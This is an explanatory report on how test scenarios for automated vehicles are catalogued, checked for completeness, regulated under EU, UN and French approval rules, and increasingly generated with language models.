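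If the van leaves plenty of room, the last part changes from approach_lead to follow_lead, and the cut-in is harmless. The van may have made the same lane change in both cases, because the classification depends on what the driver behind has to do next. "Approaching" also includes drivers who only ease off the accelerator, so a tester looking for hard braking has to search the deceleration values that the program stores with each scenario.

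The researchers defined nine scenarios in which a car staying in its lane must react to avoid a collision, and 19 in which a car changing lane must do so. They derived these from where the other vehicle starts and which side of the car it would hit.

Engineers can join the parts into sequences of any length. The project's manual, *Evidenzorientierte Ableitung von sicherheitsrelevanten Grundszenarien für die Fahrdomäne Bundesautobahn Codebook* (2021), therefore states that there are infinitely many possible scenarios and that nobody can capture them all. This means that only the list of parts can be complete.

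### What the experts added and what the drones added

Fourteen outside experts reviewed a draft of the catalogue in an online workshop. Most of their additions were rare events, such as a wrong-way driver, a vehicle reversing towards the automated car, or one overtaking within the car's own lane, as a motorcycle might. They also advised against listing "ghost objects", which a sensor reports although nothing is there, because these come from the driving system rather than the traffic. Sensor errors therefore need a separate analysis.

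The recordings came from highD, a public data set of vehicle paths taken from drone videos filmed in 2017 and 2018 at six places near Cologne. It covers 16 hours, about 110,000 vehicles and 44,500 km of driving, on road sections about 420 m long. Drivers could not see the drone, so they presumably drove as usual. *Highway traffic data* (2019), an early analysis of highD, notes that large public data sets of natural driving are rare, which helps explain why so many researchers rely on highD.

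The program found more than 600,000 basic scenarios. Free driving was the most common state, ahead of following and approaching. Traffic jams were rare because only a few recordings contain one.

Running the program also revealed gaps in the catalogue. Sometimes a vehicle was still moving into the lane ahead when a second vehicle entered the space behind it. In other cases, one vehicle left the lane while another entered. The catalogue allowed only one transition at a time, so the program had to cut one short. Weber and colleagues added "incomplete" versions of these transitions so that analysts can recognise the shortened ones.

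The two checks found different kinds of omission. Sixteen hours of film is far too short to rely on for capturing a wrong-way driver, but anyone who listens to traffic news can think of one. People in a workshop, however, are unlikely to imagine one lane change interrupting another halfway through.

The check had several weaknesses, which the researchers describe openly:

- **Flickering:** 29% of the following episodes and 26% of the approaches to a vehicle ahead lasted less than half a second. The boundaries between states are sharp, so small measurement errors can push a car back and forth across them. The figure of 600,000 therefore overstates the number of separate events.
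- **Short stretches of road:** Only 43% of lane changes ended within the filmed section. The complete ones averaged 213 m, so two of them, as in overtaking, would already take 426 m.
- **Loose definitions:** A driver who passes a lorry, drops back and returns behind it would count as having overtaken it. The researchers saw no such error, but they could not check the whole data set by eye. They watched two recordings from each place.

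The program found no instance of one of the nine collision scenarios, in which a vehicle stays alongside the car and drifts into it. This is no reason to remove the scenario, because finding none in 44,500 km is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one every 14,800 km, by the same calculation as for accident-free test distances.

### Why everything fitted

The program assigned every moment of every journey to a state or transition. The definitions guarantee this result whatever traffic the drones filmed, so it is not strong evidence that the catalogue is complete. Wiedemann's boundaries divide all possible gaps and speed differences among the states, and a car that nothing ahead influences is classed as free driving.

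The program also did not need the complicating factors. The vehicle paths in highD contain no information about signs, grip, gradients or weather, which analysts would have to get from maps, weather services or other sources. The recordings tested only the part of the catalogue that concerns moving vehicles, so the rest relied on expert judgement.

In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024), De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp distinguish whether the driving data contain all relevant details of the ODD from whether the scenarios describe all relevant details in the data. The scenarios include dense jams, but highD contains very few, so more filming would help. The interrupted lane changes were in highD but missing from the scenarios, which only better definitions could help with. The paper also warns that a high coverage score does not rule out either gap.

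### How long it takes to see every type

Suppose there are n types of scene, all equally common, and each observation is independent of the others. Once an observer has seen k types, the chance that the next observation is new is (n − k)/n, so the average wait for a new type is n/(n − k) observations. Adding up the waits gives the average number of observations needed to see them all:

n · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

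Mathematicians call this the coupon-collector problem, after people who collect a set of coupons from packets of goods. With 50 types, seeing every type at least once takes about 225 observations on average. The first ten types take about 11 of these, and the last type alone takes 50.

Some types of traffic scene are much more common than others. If 49 types are frequent and one occurs once in a million observations, the average number of observations needed to see all 50 rises to about a million, because the rare type takes that long to appear. A 95% chance of seeing that type requires three million observations.

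Nobody knows how common an unseen scenario type is, so Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues assumed a frequency in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (2019). They added an imaginary type with that frequency to the known ones, then simulated how many observations were needed for a 95% chance of seeing every type, including the imaginary one. A data set of that size would probably contain any real type at least as common as the imaginary one.

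In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) reproduce the results that Hauer and colleagues obtained with artificial data. For an imaginary type that occurs once in a thousand observations, they needed 2,991 observations with 15 known types and 3,001 with 45. For one that occurs once in ten thousand, they needed about 30,000 in both cases. The number of known types hardly mattered, because the imaginary type took longest to appear.

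The 95% figure applies to one hidden type. If ten hidden types each occurred once in a thousand observations, the chance of seeing all ten in 3,000 observations would be about 60%.

### The chance that the next observation is new

Another estimate needs no imaginary type. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If N is the number of observations and N₁ the number of types seen exactly once, the chance that the next observation belongs to a new type is approximately

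N₁/N

For example, suppose analysts sort 1,000 motorway scenarios into 40 types, six of which occur only once. The estimated chance that the next scenario will be of a new type is 6/1,000, or 0.6%. This is the chance that a scenario picked at random from the 1,000 is of a type not found among the other 999.

If every type has occurred at least twice, the estimated chance of meeting a new type is zero, but the true chance could still be up to about 3/N, here 0.3%. Even a small chance matters on the road. The program found about 13 basic scenarios per kilometre in highD, so if one in 10,000 were of a new type, a car would meet a new type about every 740 km.

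Good–Turing estimates also assume that the next observation comes from the same source as the previous ones and is independent of them. Vehicles in one drone recording share the same road, weather and time of day. The highD dataset contains thousands of observations of how drivers change lane, but it covers the road layout of only six places. An estimate based on it does not apply to a mountain motorway in snow.

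### The same recordings in 64, 128 and 253 types

Roßberg and colleagues applied the coupon-collector method to highD. They extracted three-second scenarios with up to nine vehicles each and trained a neural network on 9,841 of them. The network reduces each scenario to 64 numbers and assigns it to the most similar of a fixed number of representatives, which serve as the types. They trained three versions, with 64, 128 and 256 representatives. The largest version used only 253 of its 256 representatives.

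They then calculated how many scenarios a data set needs for a 95% chance of including every known type and one hidden type:

| Known types | Hidden type: 1 in 1,000 | Hidden type: 1 in 10,000 | Hidden type: 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

Whether the recordings count as complete depends on how finely the researchers sort them. With 64 types, the 9,841 training scenarios are more than twice the number the method requires for a one-in-a-thousand hidden type, but with 128 types they are only a third of the required number.

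Roßberg and colleagues see a contradiction with Hauer and colleagues, who found that the number of types made almost no difference. The figures suggest that the results differ because, with 128 types, the collector was waiting for a rare known type rather than the hidden one. A type represented by one of 9,841 scenarios would need about 29,500 observations for a 95% chance of appearing. This is close to the result for 128 types, so the rarest of them probably contained a single training scenario. In the last column, where the hidden type is the rarest in every version, the number of known types again makes almost no difference.

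These numbers do not correspond to hours of filming, because the researchers balanced the data so that keeping lane, changing left and changing right were about equally common. On a real motorway, drivers keep their lane most of the time. The researchers also call the results approximations, because they ran far fewer simulations than their formula required.

The study also could not show whether new types had stopped appearing, because the researchers set the number of types in advance and the network assigns every scenario to one of them, however poor the match. Some matches appear to have been poor. When the network reconstructed scenarios from their types, its error was about eleven times as large for scenarios it had not trained on as for those it had. It may have learned the training scenarios too closely, or the types may not describe other traffic well. In either case, the scenarios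 with the largest errors would be the best place to look for missing types.

### A missing word

All these measures count types, so their results depend on how types are defined. If the only type is "driving", one observation completes the catalogue. If every recorded path is its own type, then N₁ equals N, the Good–Turing estimate stays at 100%, and no amount of data completes the catalogue. A useful number of types lies between these extremes, but Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable measure for choosing it. More types made the representatives more accurate but did not improve the network's predictions of whether a driver would change lane.

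A fixed catalogue can also make data appear complete when an entry is missing. Before the workshop, the motorway catalogue had no entry for a vehicle that overtakes within the car's own lane. A program using that draft would probably have recorded a motorcycle doing this as an ordinary passing vehicle or as one entering the lane. A thousand more such motorcycles would have raised one of those counts and lowered the Good–Turing estimate.

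The same problem affects methods that describe scenarios with tags, such as "cut-in" or "rain". In an approach first published in 2019, De Gelder and colleagues use tags to estimate how well recorded scenarios cover an ODD. Roßberg and colleagues object that this approach relies heavily on experts and cannot detect a scenario for which no tag exists. Their own network needs fewer expert decisions, but people still chose its inputs, which are only positions and speeds. It therefore cannot distinguish a car with its hazard lights on from one without.

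In *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts* (2024), Glasmacher, Weber and colleagues use logical rules for classifying traffic to examine whether a scheme for describing scenarios is complete. These rules can show that the definitions leave no gaps, as when every car is either changing lane or not. But a scheme without gaps can still put two very different dangers under the same name.

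A catalogue could instead leave some observations unclassified. In open-world learning, which Balasubramanian and colleagues have applied to traffic scenarios, a program sets aside observations that fit no known category, and these can become new categories. For the motorway catalogue, this would mean flagging cars whose movements fit their assigned state badly. Someone would then have to watch the film and decide whether the cause was a measurement error, an odd driver or a state missing from the catalogue. The program could still flag only differences that the sensors had recorded.

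Even if every type were found, testers would still have to decide how to test each one. In *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes*, Putze, de Graaff and colleagues (2026) measure how much the concrete scenarios drawn from one type vary, and they assume that the set of types covers the ODD.

Companies that test automated vehicles have not solved this problem either. Practitioners at several companies, interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), said they keep adding recorded and generated scenarios to their collections. None reported an established method for deciding when a collection covers enough.

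## Who chooses the scenes: European and French rules

Approval authorities must decide whether an automated vehicle may go on sale even though nobody can show that the catalogue of scenes used to validate it is complete. They can publish a list of scenes that every vehicle must pass, or they can let the manufacturer choose the scenes and then review its reasoning. The European Union combines the two approaches.

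### About ten scenarios and a duty to find the rest

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the type approval of driving systems for fully automated vehicles, which is the official check before a model goes on sale. It covers vehicles that drive within a predefined area, vehicles that follow a fixed route between two points, and cars that park themselves.

Manufacturers have to consider a minimum set of traffic scenarios. DGITM's *What is the contribution of lists of functional scenarios* (2024), a paper from the French transport ministry, puts their number at about ten. Some come with exact limits:

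| Scenario | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can | Avoid a collision, unless another vehicle has just cut in |
| A vehicle cuts in | Avoid a collision if the time to collision is above a threshold |
| A visible pedestrian crosses at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist at up to 15 km/h | Avoid a collision when driving at up to 60 km/h |
| A hidden pedestrian or cyclist crosses | Reduce the speed at impact by at least 20 km/h |
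| The vehicle enters a motorway | Adapt to the speed of the traffic and signal |
| The vehicle passes a toll station | Choose the right gate and keep to the speed limit |

The threshold for cut-ins is

TTC = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the difference in speed, β the automated vehicle's full braking (6 m/s²), ρ the 0.1 s before it starts to brake and τ the 0.3 s it needs to reach full braking. At a difference of 30 km/h the threshold is 0.94 s, or a gap of just under 8 m once the other vehicle is 30 cm into the lane. The Japanese association's careful driver needs 1.15 s to judge the danger and begin braking. The European formula allows a machine much less time, although it applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 s before cutting in. For a bus with standing passengers, β is only 2.4 m/s², which raises the threshold to 1.9 s. A bus may therefore fail to avoid a cut-in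 that a car must avoid, presumably because harder braking would throw its passengers over.

These limits apply in all weather. On a road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, a car can brake at only about 3 m/s², so it cannot meet the cut-in requirement by braking alone. The manufacturer can exclude such roads from the ODD. The manufacturer can also depart from the official values if it documents its own assumptions, shows that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk and supports this with data from vehicles in service.

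The limit for hidden pedestrians is lenient, because a car travelling at 50 km/h can meet it and still hit a child at 30 km/h. Manufacturers must also make the vehicle anticipate hidden pedestrians, but this separate requirement includes no figures, so the authority has to judge whether the car slowed enough beside the parked vans.

Manufacturers must generate all other scenarios themselves, to cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations within the ODD. These include failures of the vehicle and, if it depends on remote staff, problems with the remote support. In the method recommended in an appendix, engineers start from the ODD and list the objects in it, what each object can do and how the vehicle should respond. A shopping trolley, for example, may be standing in the lane or rolling into it. Engineers may use both recorded data and expert knowledge, and should not limit parameters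 to recorded values.

The European Commission does not specify how frequent an event must be to count as reasonably foreseeable. Its definition of critical scenarios even includes conditions with an "exceptionally low probability of occurrence", which makes the limit harder to set. Guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) covers the requirements and the evidence for them. DGITM cites an appendix to the JRC's interpretation of the regulation for how to move from generating scenarios to selecting them.

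### Tests that the authority can vary

The regulation also lists tests that the approval authority must conduct or witness, except those outside the vehicle's ODD. The authority chooses the exact values, such as the vehicle's speed, the lane's curvature and an obstacle's position, and can add other scenarios from the ODD. Manufacturers therefore know in advance, for example, that a vehicle that can change lanes will face another vehicle moving into the same space, but they do not know at what speed.

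The tests must provide "sufficient test coverage", a term the European Commission does not define. For conditions the authority does not test, the manufacturer must show by other means that the vehicle remains under control. The Commission suggests a target of no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. A thousand vehicles would have to run day and night for almost three and a half years without a death to show with 95% confidence that they meet this target. When approving a vehicle, the authority therefore has to rely on documents, simulations and a limited number of tests. The manufacturer remains responsible for the vehicle's safety after approval.

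### Valet parking and the smallest relevant object

The EU's small-series scheme limits registrations of each type of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares the way for lifting this limit, starting with automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h. It adds a list of parking scenarios, from which the manufacturer selects those relevant to its ODD. The authority sets the criteria for passing and may require more scenarios.

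In one test, the authority places the "smallest relevant object" in up to eight positions along the car's path, including behind a bend and just beyond a ramp. The European Commission defines this object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and leaves the manufacturer to specify it. If a system cannot detect anyone less than 80 cm tall, the manufacturer could specify an 80 cm object, and the test would not reveal that the car fails to stop for a crawling baby.

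The manufacturer would still break the rules if the car hit the baby, because the amendment separately requires the system to avoid every collision with road users in its path. But the listed test would reveal the problem only if the authority asked for a smaller object. The authority should therefore question the manufacturer's specification early.

### The UN regulation relies on a safety case

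The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted, and the vote was unanimous. Manufacturers can sell vehicles made in one party to the agreement in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China are not parties, but identical rules passed in a second vote under another agreement. A UN official expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the new regulation under the 1958 agreement as number 185.

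Manufacturers have to present a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. Japan's representative explained in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on this case, the company's safety management and the monitoring of vehicles in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

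DGITM summarises the text the UN negotiators worked from, which requires manufacturers to cover normal driving, critical situations and failures, combine several sources of scenarios, and choose some parameters at random. In normal traffic, the vehicle must neither cause a collision nor force anyone else to take evasive action. It must also recognise the limits of its ODD, anticipate foreseeable exits from it, and respond safely when one of its conditions no longer holds. The manufacturer has to work out which scenes would test these requirements for behaviour.

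The rules do not provide a common vocabulary for the ODD, which GlobalAutoRegs lists among the topics the UN working group left out of the original versions. Two manufacturers can therefore describe the same road in different terms, which makes it hard for an authority to check whether they have excluded the same scenes. The group is also writing guidance on interpreting the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives September 2026 as the planned date for a revised draft. China told the UN group in January that its national rules follow the UN draft but are more detailed.

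### Two French routes to a list

DGITM's *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022) describes scenarios in five layers: the static surroundings, the vehicle's intended manoeuvre, a hazard, the system's response, and anything that makes the response harder, such as poor visibility. For example, combining five road layouts, six manoeuvres, ten hazards and four complicating conditions would give 1,200 scenarios.

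DGITM concedes that a method for generating scenarios does not demonstrate safety, because it cannot show that the manufacturer considered everything reasonably foreseeable, that the design includes a response to each scenario, or that the response is safe. DGITM examined whether a finite list could help check the first two points. Checking the third requires tests and simulations.

Engineers can obtain such a list deductively, by generating as many scenarios as possible and then selecting those that best represent the rest, especially the most severe. According to DGITM, the main difficulty is the mathematical rigour this would require. To keep 30 of the 1,200 scenarios, for instance, engineers would need a measure of severity that applies to both a skidding lorry and a hidden child, and a reason to believe that the other 1,170 add nothing.

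The inductive approach starts from expert opinion. DGITM classes the EU's list as inductive, along with American lists and the Dutch idea of a driving licence for automated vehicles. The weakness of this approach is that experts can hardly document that their list is representative, particularly of the most severe situations.

The two routes can be combined. *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems*, an earlier DGITM paper from January 2024, begins with the EU's scenarios, which mostly involve the automated vehicle and one other road user. It then adds vehicles that hide another road user or block the manoeuvre, followed by entirely new scenarios. These additions make the expert list longer but still depend on which scenarios the experts started with.

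### The September 2024 seminar

On 5 September 2024 DGITM brought together officials from the transport and interior ministries, the testing company UTAC and the research institute SystemX. Its list of participants does not include any vehicle manufacturers. They wrote scenarios for seven families:

| Family | Example |
|---|---|
| Driving-test manoeuvres | Joining a main road with a restricted view |
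| Common accidents | Someone opens the door of a parked car into the road |
| Conflicts at intersections | A lorry is stuck and blocks the way |
| Pedestrians and cyclists elsewhere | A pedestrian on a crossing stops and turns back |
| Secondary accidents | The car brakes for an object that other drivers cannot see |
| Caution without immediate danger | A group with flags and banners blocks part of the view |
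| Courtesy | The car slows down at a puddle to avoid splashing pedestrians |

The lists have more than 200 entries, including some duplicates, which DGITM does not consider a problem. They cover much more than crashes between two vehicles. In the family of secondary accidents, the car's response to one road user endangers another. The family of courtesy includes situations, such as the puddle, that people would not have identified from accident records.

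But the lists also show the weakness of the inductive route. The second family is meant to contain the scenarios most common in accident data, yet DGITM gives no frequencies for them. One entry, an encounter with an oversized convoy, is unlikely to be among the most common causes of accidents.

The seminar also led DGITM to recommend combining features in a fixed order. Where two road users might collide or need to give way to each other, engineers start with what each is doing, such as an automated car turning right while a cyclist beside it goes straight on. They then add a place, such as a street with a cycle lane, then anything that blocks the view, such as a parked van, and finally speeds and angles.

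For scenes that mainly require caution, engineers describe the street before they choose the car's manoeuvre, because the right manoeuvre depends on the place. A car passing a bus stop near a school, for example, should slow down whether or not a child is about to run out.

DGITM uses this order because it considers interactions between road users much the same everywhere, while roads and visibility depend on the ODD. A regulator can therefore list the interactions once for all manufacturers, who then apply them to their own roads. This saves work but can hide a danger that exists only in one kind of place, such as a tunnel where the lighting changes suddenly.

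The participants also found they could derive scenarios from general duties in the highway code. A specific rule, such as stopping at a stop sign, is easy to test but covers few situations. The general duty "Do not be surprised and do not surprise others" covers far more, including braking with a vehicle close behind and following a vehicle that swerves and reveals an obstacle, but testers have to decide how sudden a manoeuvre must be to count as a surprise.

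### Dividing the work

DGITM proposes that the regulator list families of scenarios that represent common situations in common ODDs. The manufacturer defines its own ODD and justifies leaving out any family that lies entirely outside it. For the remaining families, it has to defend a "severity envelope", the set of most severe cases that it has considered. The proposal differs from the EU regulation mainly in how much the manufacturer has to justify:

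| Decision | EU regulation | DGITM's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| Scenarios to consider | Commission sets a minimum, manufacturer generates the rest | Regulator lists representative families, manufacturer remains responsible for everything foreseeable |
| Exclusions | Listed scenarios outside the ODD do not apply | Manufacturer justifies each excluded family |
| Most severe values | Commission sets some, manufacturer sets the rest | Manufacturer sets and defends them |
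| Exact test values | Approval authority | Random selection within the envelope |

If a manufacturer ignores a listed family of scenarios that its vehicle's ODD includes, the regulator has good reason to suspect that the manufacturer has not considered everything reasonably foreseeable. But handling every listed scenario safely would not prove that the vehicle is safe. DGITM insists on this because the regulator would otherwise be responsible for having chosen the right scenarios. DGITM leaves open whether an independent third party should check each step.

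What a manufacturer can exclude also depends on what belongs in an ODD. In its 2022 paper, DGITM keeps hazards out of the ODD description. Otherwise a system could be fully automated for some hazards and not for others, and the driver could not know when to expect a request to take over. Under this approach, a manufacturer could exclude fog or motorways, but not swerving cyclists.

### Does the hardest case cover the easier ones?

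The severity envelope saves work only if a safe response to the most severe cases guarantees a safe response to all less severe ones. DGITM gives lower speeds and better visibility as examples of less extreme conditions.

Suppose a car brakes at 6 m/s² once its radar has detected something in its lane for half a second. Its ODD allows speeds of 10 to 60 km/h and requires at least 35 m of visibility. If a stationary vehicle is in the lane, the car needs

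0.5v + v²/12

metres to stop, where v is its speed in metres per second. At 60 km/h this is 31.5 m, so it stops 3.5 m short of the vehicle. Both terms become smaller as speed falls, and better visibility leaves more room. If grip and detection stay the same, one successful test at 60 km/h with 35 m of visibility therefore covers all the easier cases.

Now replace the vehicle with a metal manhole lid that the car could safely drive over. Suppose the radar mistakes the lid for an obstacle, but only while it is between 12 m and 6 m ahead. The car passes through this zone more slowly at low speed, which gives the software more time to react:

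| Speed | Stopping distance for the vehicle | Time for which the lid looks like an obstacle | Brakes for the lid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 31.5 m | 0.36 s | No |
| 40 km/h | 15.8 m | 0.54 s | Yes |
| 20 km/h | 5.4 m | 1.08 s | Yes |

The false alarm occurs at any speed below about 43 km/h, so the test at 60 km/h would not reveal it. At 20 km/h, a driver following 6 m behind who takes 1.5 s to react would run into the car.

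The manufacturer could put false alarms in a separate family and treat low speed as the most severe case. The EU regulation already includes a test for unnecessary hard braking before objects such as manhole lids and small branches, at speeds up to the system's maximum. But a tester who assumes the maximum speed is the hardest case would still miss false alarms that occur at low speed.

Schäfer and Cichon's simulated locomotive had a similar fault, as it failed to detect the largest cubes. A tester who assumed that small obstacles are the hardest to detect, and so tested only the smallest cube, would have approved it.

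DGITM mentions choosing the exact tests at random within the envelope. This would quickly reveal the manhole fault, which affects about two-thirds of the permitted speed range. But a fault that affects only 1% of cases would take about 300 random tests to find with 95% probability. Manufacturers should therefore also have to explain why they expect difficulty to rise steadily with each parameter. Where they cannot explain this, they should have to test intermediate values.

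### For and against finite lists

A published list makes omissions easier to find. If a manufacturer's catalogue contains no roundabouts although the vehicle's ODD includes them, a reviewer with the list can ask why. Authorities can also compare two vehicles more fairly if both must respond to the same pedestrian at the same speed.

However, developers can design a vehicle to pass the listed tests. With the EU's cut-in threshold, they might tune a car to avoid a collision at 0.94 s but do little at 0.9 s. The European Commission limits this by allowing a vehicle to switch from avoiding a collision to reducing its severity only if the manufacturer can show that the switch makes people safer. The authority can also vary the test values, although this makes vehicles' results harder to compare. It could use one fixed set of tests for comparison and additional, unannounced ones for approval.

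DGITM also worries that a finite list could conflict with the aim of covering as many situations as possible. A manufacturer might stop looking for other situations once it has dealt with every entry, and blame the regulator if an accident involves one that isn't listed. The French proposal reduces this risk by keeping the list general and the manufacturer responsible for whatever is missing. The list is therefore more useful for checking a manufacturer's own catalogue than as a complete test.

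An earlier list comes from the United States. *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018), written for the road safety agency NHTSA, identified 24 automated driving features that companies were developing or proposing, and sorted them into seven types. Each test combines a manoeuvre, elements of the ODD, the objects or events to which the vehicle must respond, and the vehicle's behaviour after a failure. In one sample procedure, the vehicle changes lane on a straight road at 15 mph. According to DGITM, the list contains about 50 functional scenarios, derived from an analysis of what typically happens before American crashes.

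Thorn and colleagues intended their framework as an example for preliminary tests, not as a requirement for approval. They also included objects in their description of the ODD, which would give developers more freedom than DGITM's approach to exclude particular hazards. NIST, the US standards institute, later concluded in a presentation that the framework describes what a test scenario consists of, but that researchers still need to work out which cases to test.

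## Language models in the role of the expert

Under the European rules, manufacturers have to generate most test scenarios themselves. This work has gone to specialists who know the traffic code, can think of unusual dangers and can describe a scene in a form a simulator accepts. Engineers now give parts of it to large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text and able to write prose or code on request.

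Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 31 studies of scenario generation. Older methods draw on experts, ontologies, recorded traffic and accident data. Newer ones use language models to turn text into scenarios, diffusion models to produce vehicle paths that resemble recorded ones, or reinforcement learning to train simulated road users with rewards. Zhou and colleagues found no standard measure of scenario quality and too little coverage of specific operational design domains (ODDs). They also warned that a scenario from a language model can read well and still contain a path that no vehicle could drive.

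Some systems start from the traffic code. In *DriveCombo* (2026), a language model splits traffic rules from several countries into the required action, what the driver has to perceive and any numerical limits. It then checks whether two rules can apply in the same scene, describes that scene in words and translates the description into simulator code. Other systems start from crash reports, regulations or an ODD.

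### Edge cases from an ODD, on a laptop

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, built a system that generates scenarios, runs them and uses the results to request more. They tested it on a simulated robot, not a car. The robot must visit up to 20 numbered tiles around a circular room in ascending order without hitting obstacles. It detects obstacles with seven laser beams, none of which points backwards.

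The researchers divided the robot's ODD into three short texts, which they call a domain ontology. One describes the room and the permitted obstacle sizes, another describes the robot, and the third gives the requirements, such as one to ten static obstacles and none at the starting point. The language model's instructions include these texts. The texts have no reasoner to derive which scenes are possible, unlike the German motorway ontology.

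The framework then repeats five steps:

1. A model specialised in code, qwen3-coder:30b, drafts four scenarios. When asked for more at once, it made errors such as unmatched brackets.
2. A program checks the format and repairs simple faults.
3. A second model, nemotron3:33b, criticises each scenario, and the first model revises it. The researchers added the second model because the first was biased towards confirming its own work.
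4. The robot attempts each scenario 50 times in simulation.
5. If it completes 45 runs or fewer, collides more than 24 times or visits less than 75% of the tiles on average, the framework requests similar scenarios. Otherwise it requests something different from the recent ones.

Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of these model-generated scenarios with 512 from each of two random generators. The robot completed about 80% of its runs in the random scenarios. It completed fewer runs and had more collisions in the model-generated ones. The tests showed that the robot cannot recognise when obstacles have boxed it in, so it keeps trying until time runs out or it pushes an obstacle aside.

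This comparison probably overstates the model's skill. The model usually chose the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, which makes almost any layout harder, while the random generators varied both numbers. A comparison with a generator that placed ten obstacles and 20 tiles at random would have shown how much of the difficulty came from the model's arrangement.

Some scenarios also had more than ten obstacles, which put them outside the ODD. The published format check tests whether coordinates are numbers but does not count the obstacles, so only the second model could have caught the error. Hodge and colleagues recommend adding an obstacle count to the ordinary software instead of lengthening the model's instructions.

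They also propose grouping the model's descriptions by theme to find out what causes failures. One of their examples shows why this needs care. In a scenario with obstacles clustered around the start, the robot collided 144 times in 50 runs. The revised version is described as having a clear initial corridor and causing fewer crashes. Collisions did fall to 89, but the number of runs in which the robot ran out of time rose from 2 to 15, which the description did not mention.

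### Regulations turned into simulator code

Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Chat2Scenic*, gave models a task closer to vehicle approval. They collected 123 scenario descriptions, 52 from UN regulations and the rest from US crash research and a public driving benchmark. In one, the vehicle ahead of the automated car swerves to avoid a stationary lorry or motorcycle, which is then directly in the automated car's path.

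The model first divides the description into the road layout, the automated car's behaviour, the other objects, and the starting and ending conditions. For each part, the system retrieves similar code examples, and the model writes a new piece that has to fit the code already written. The finished program is in Scenic, a language for describing scenes, and runs in the driving simulator CARLA.

With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 94 of the 123 programs ran (76%). Human evaluators rated how well those programs matched the descriptions at 76% on average, and Gao and colleagues multiply the two figures to get an overall accuracy of 58%. The match was 96% for weather and time of day and 91% for the road, but only 58% for moving objects. The last figure matters most for a safety test, because a scene can't test how a vehicle handles a cut-in if the other vehicles don't move as described.

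If the system recognises no weather in the description, it defaults to clear weather at noon. Many rules for manoeuvres do not mention weather, so a catalogue generated this way could consist largely of sunny scenes without anyone having chosen them.

The results also depend heavily on the model and its instructions. Gemini 3 Pro wrote programs that ran for 60% of the descriptions, while none of the open models tested exceeded 2%. Without examples or an explanation of the syntax, even Gemini 3 Flash wrote no programs that ran. Adding Scenic's documentation to the best set-up lowered its success rate from 76% to 57%.

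*PlannerForge* (Gao, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system from the same university in which the model extracts only the place, road types, traffic density, vehicle mix and duration from a request. OpenStreetMap supplies the roads, and the traffic simulator SUMO moves the vehicles. With the work divided this way, the newer open model Qwen3.6:35B matched commercial models on three of five tasks, which shows that open models do not perform poorly under every division of work.

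PlannerForge also offers a rare comparison with a generator that does not use a language model, Scenario Factory 2.0. From 200 requests in ordinary language, PlannerForge produced 193 executable scenarios and Scenario Factory 2.0 produced 144. Such requests favour PlannerForge, and an executable scenario is not necessarily a useful test. SUMO moves its vehicles using models of car-following and lane-changing, which make the movements plausible but may exclude the odd behaviour that a tester is looking for.

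### A model proposes and a checker rejects

In a hybrid system, the language model drafts a scenario and ordinary software accepts or rejects it. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the model write conditions in signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true and when. Each condition belongs to one vehicle and may change only that vehicle's path.

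In one of their own specifications, a car follows a vehicle that brakes harder than 3.5 m/s² for a second. The braking must be dangerous enough that the car would hit the vehicle if it continued unchanged. The danger becomes observable at time t*, when the vehicle starts to decelerate at more than 2 m/s² for at least 0.4 s. The car may react 0.6 s after t*.

A program called a type checker examines each draft before anything moves. Suppose the model writes one of these conditions for the car:

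| Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|
| From 0 s to the end, stay more than 0.05 m from the vehicle ahead | Rejected, because the car would have to respond to the other vehicle before the danger is observable |
| From t* + 0.6 s to the end, stay more than 0.05 m from the vehicle ahead | Accepted |

The checker also rejects unknown terms and impossible accelerations. It reports which condition broke which rule, and the model has up to three rounds to repair the draft. A solver then changes an existing traffic scene as little as possible to meet the conditions, and a monitor checks the result.

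In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 14 types of pre-crash situation from the US road safety agency NHTSA. Separate programs judged whether the requested danger occurred and whether the automated car avoided it. Of 698 attempts, 152 passed (22%). GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest rate, 14 of 42 (33%), but the models did not all attempt the same types.

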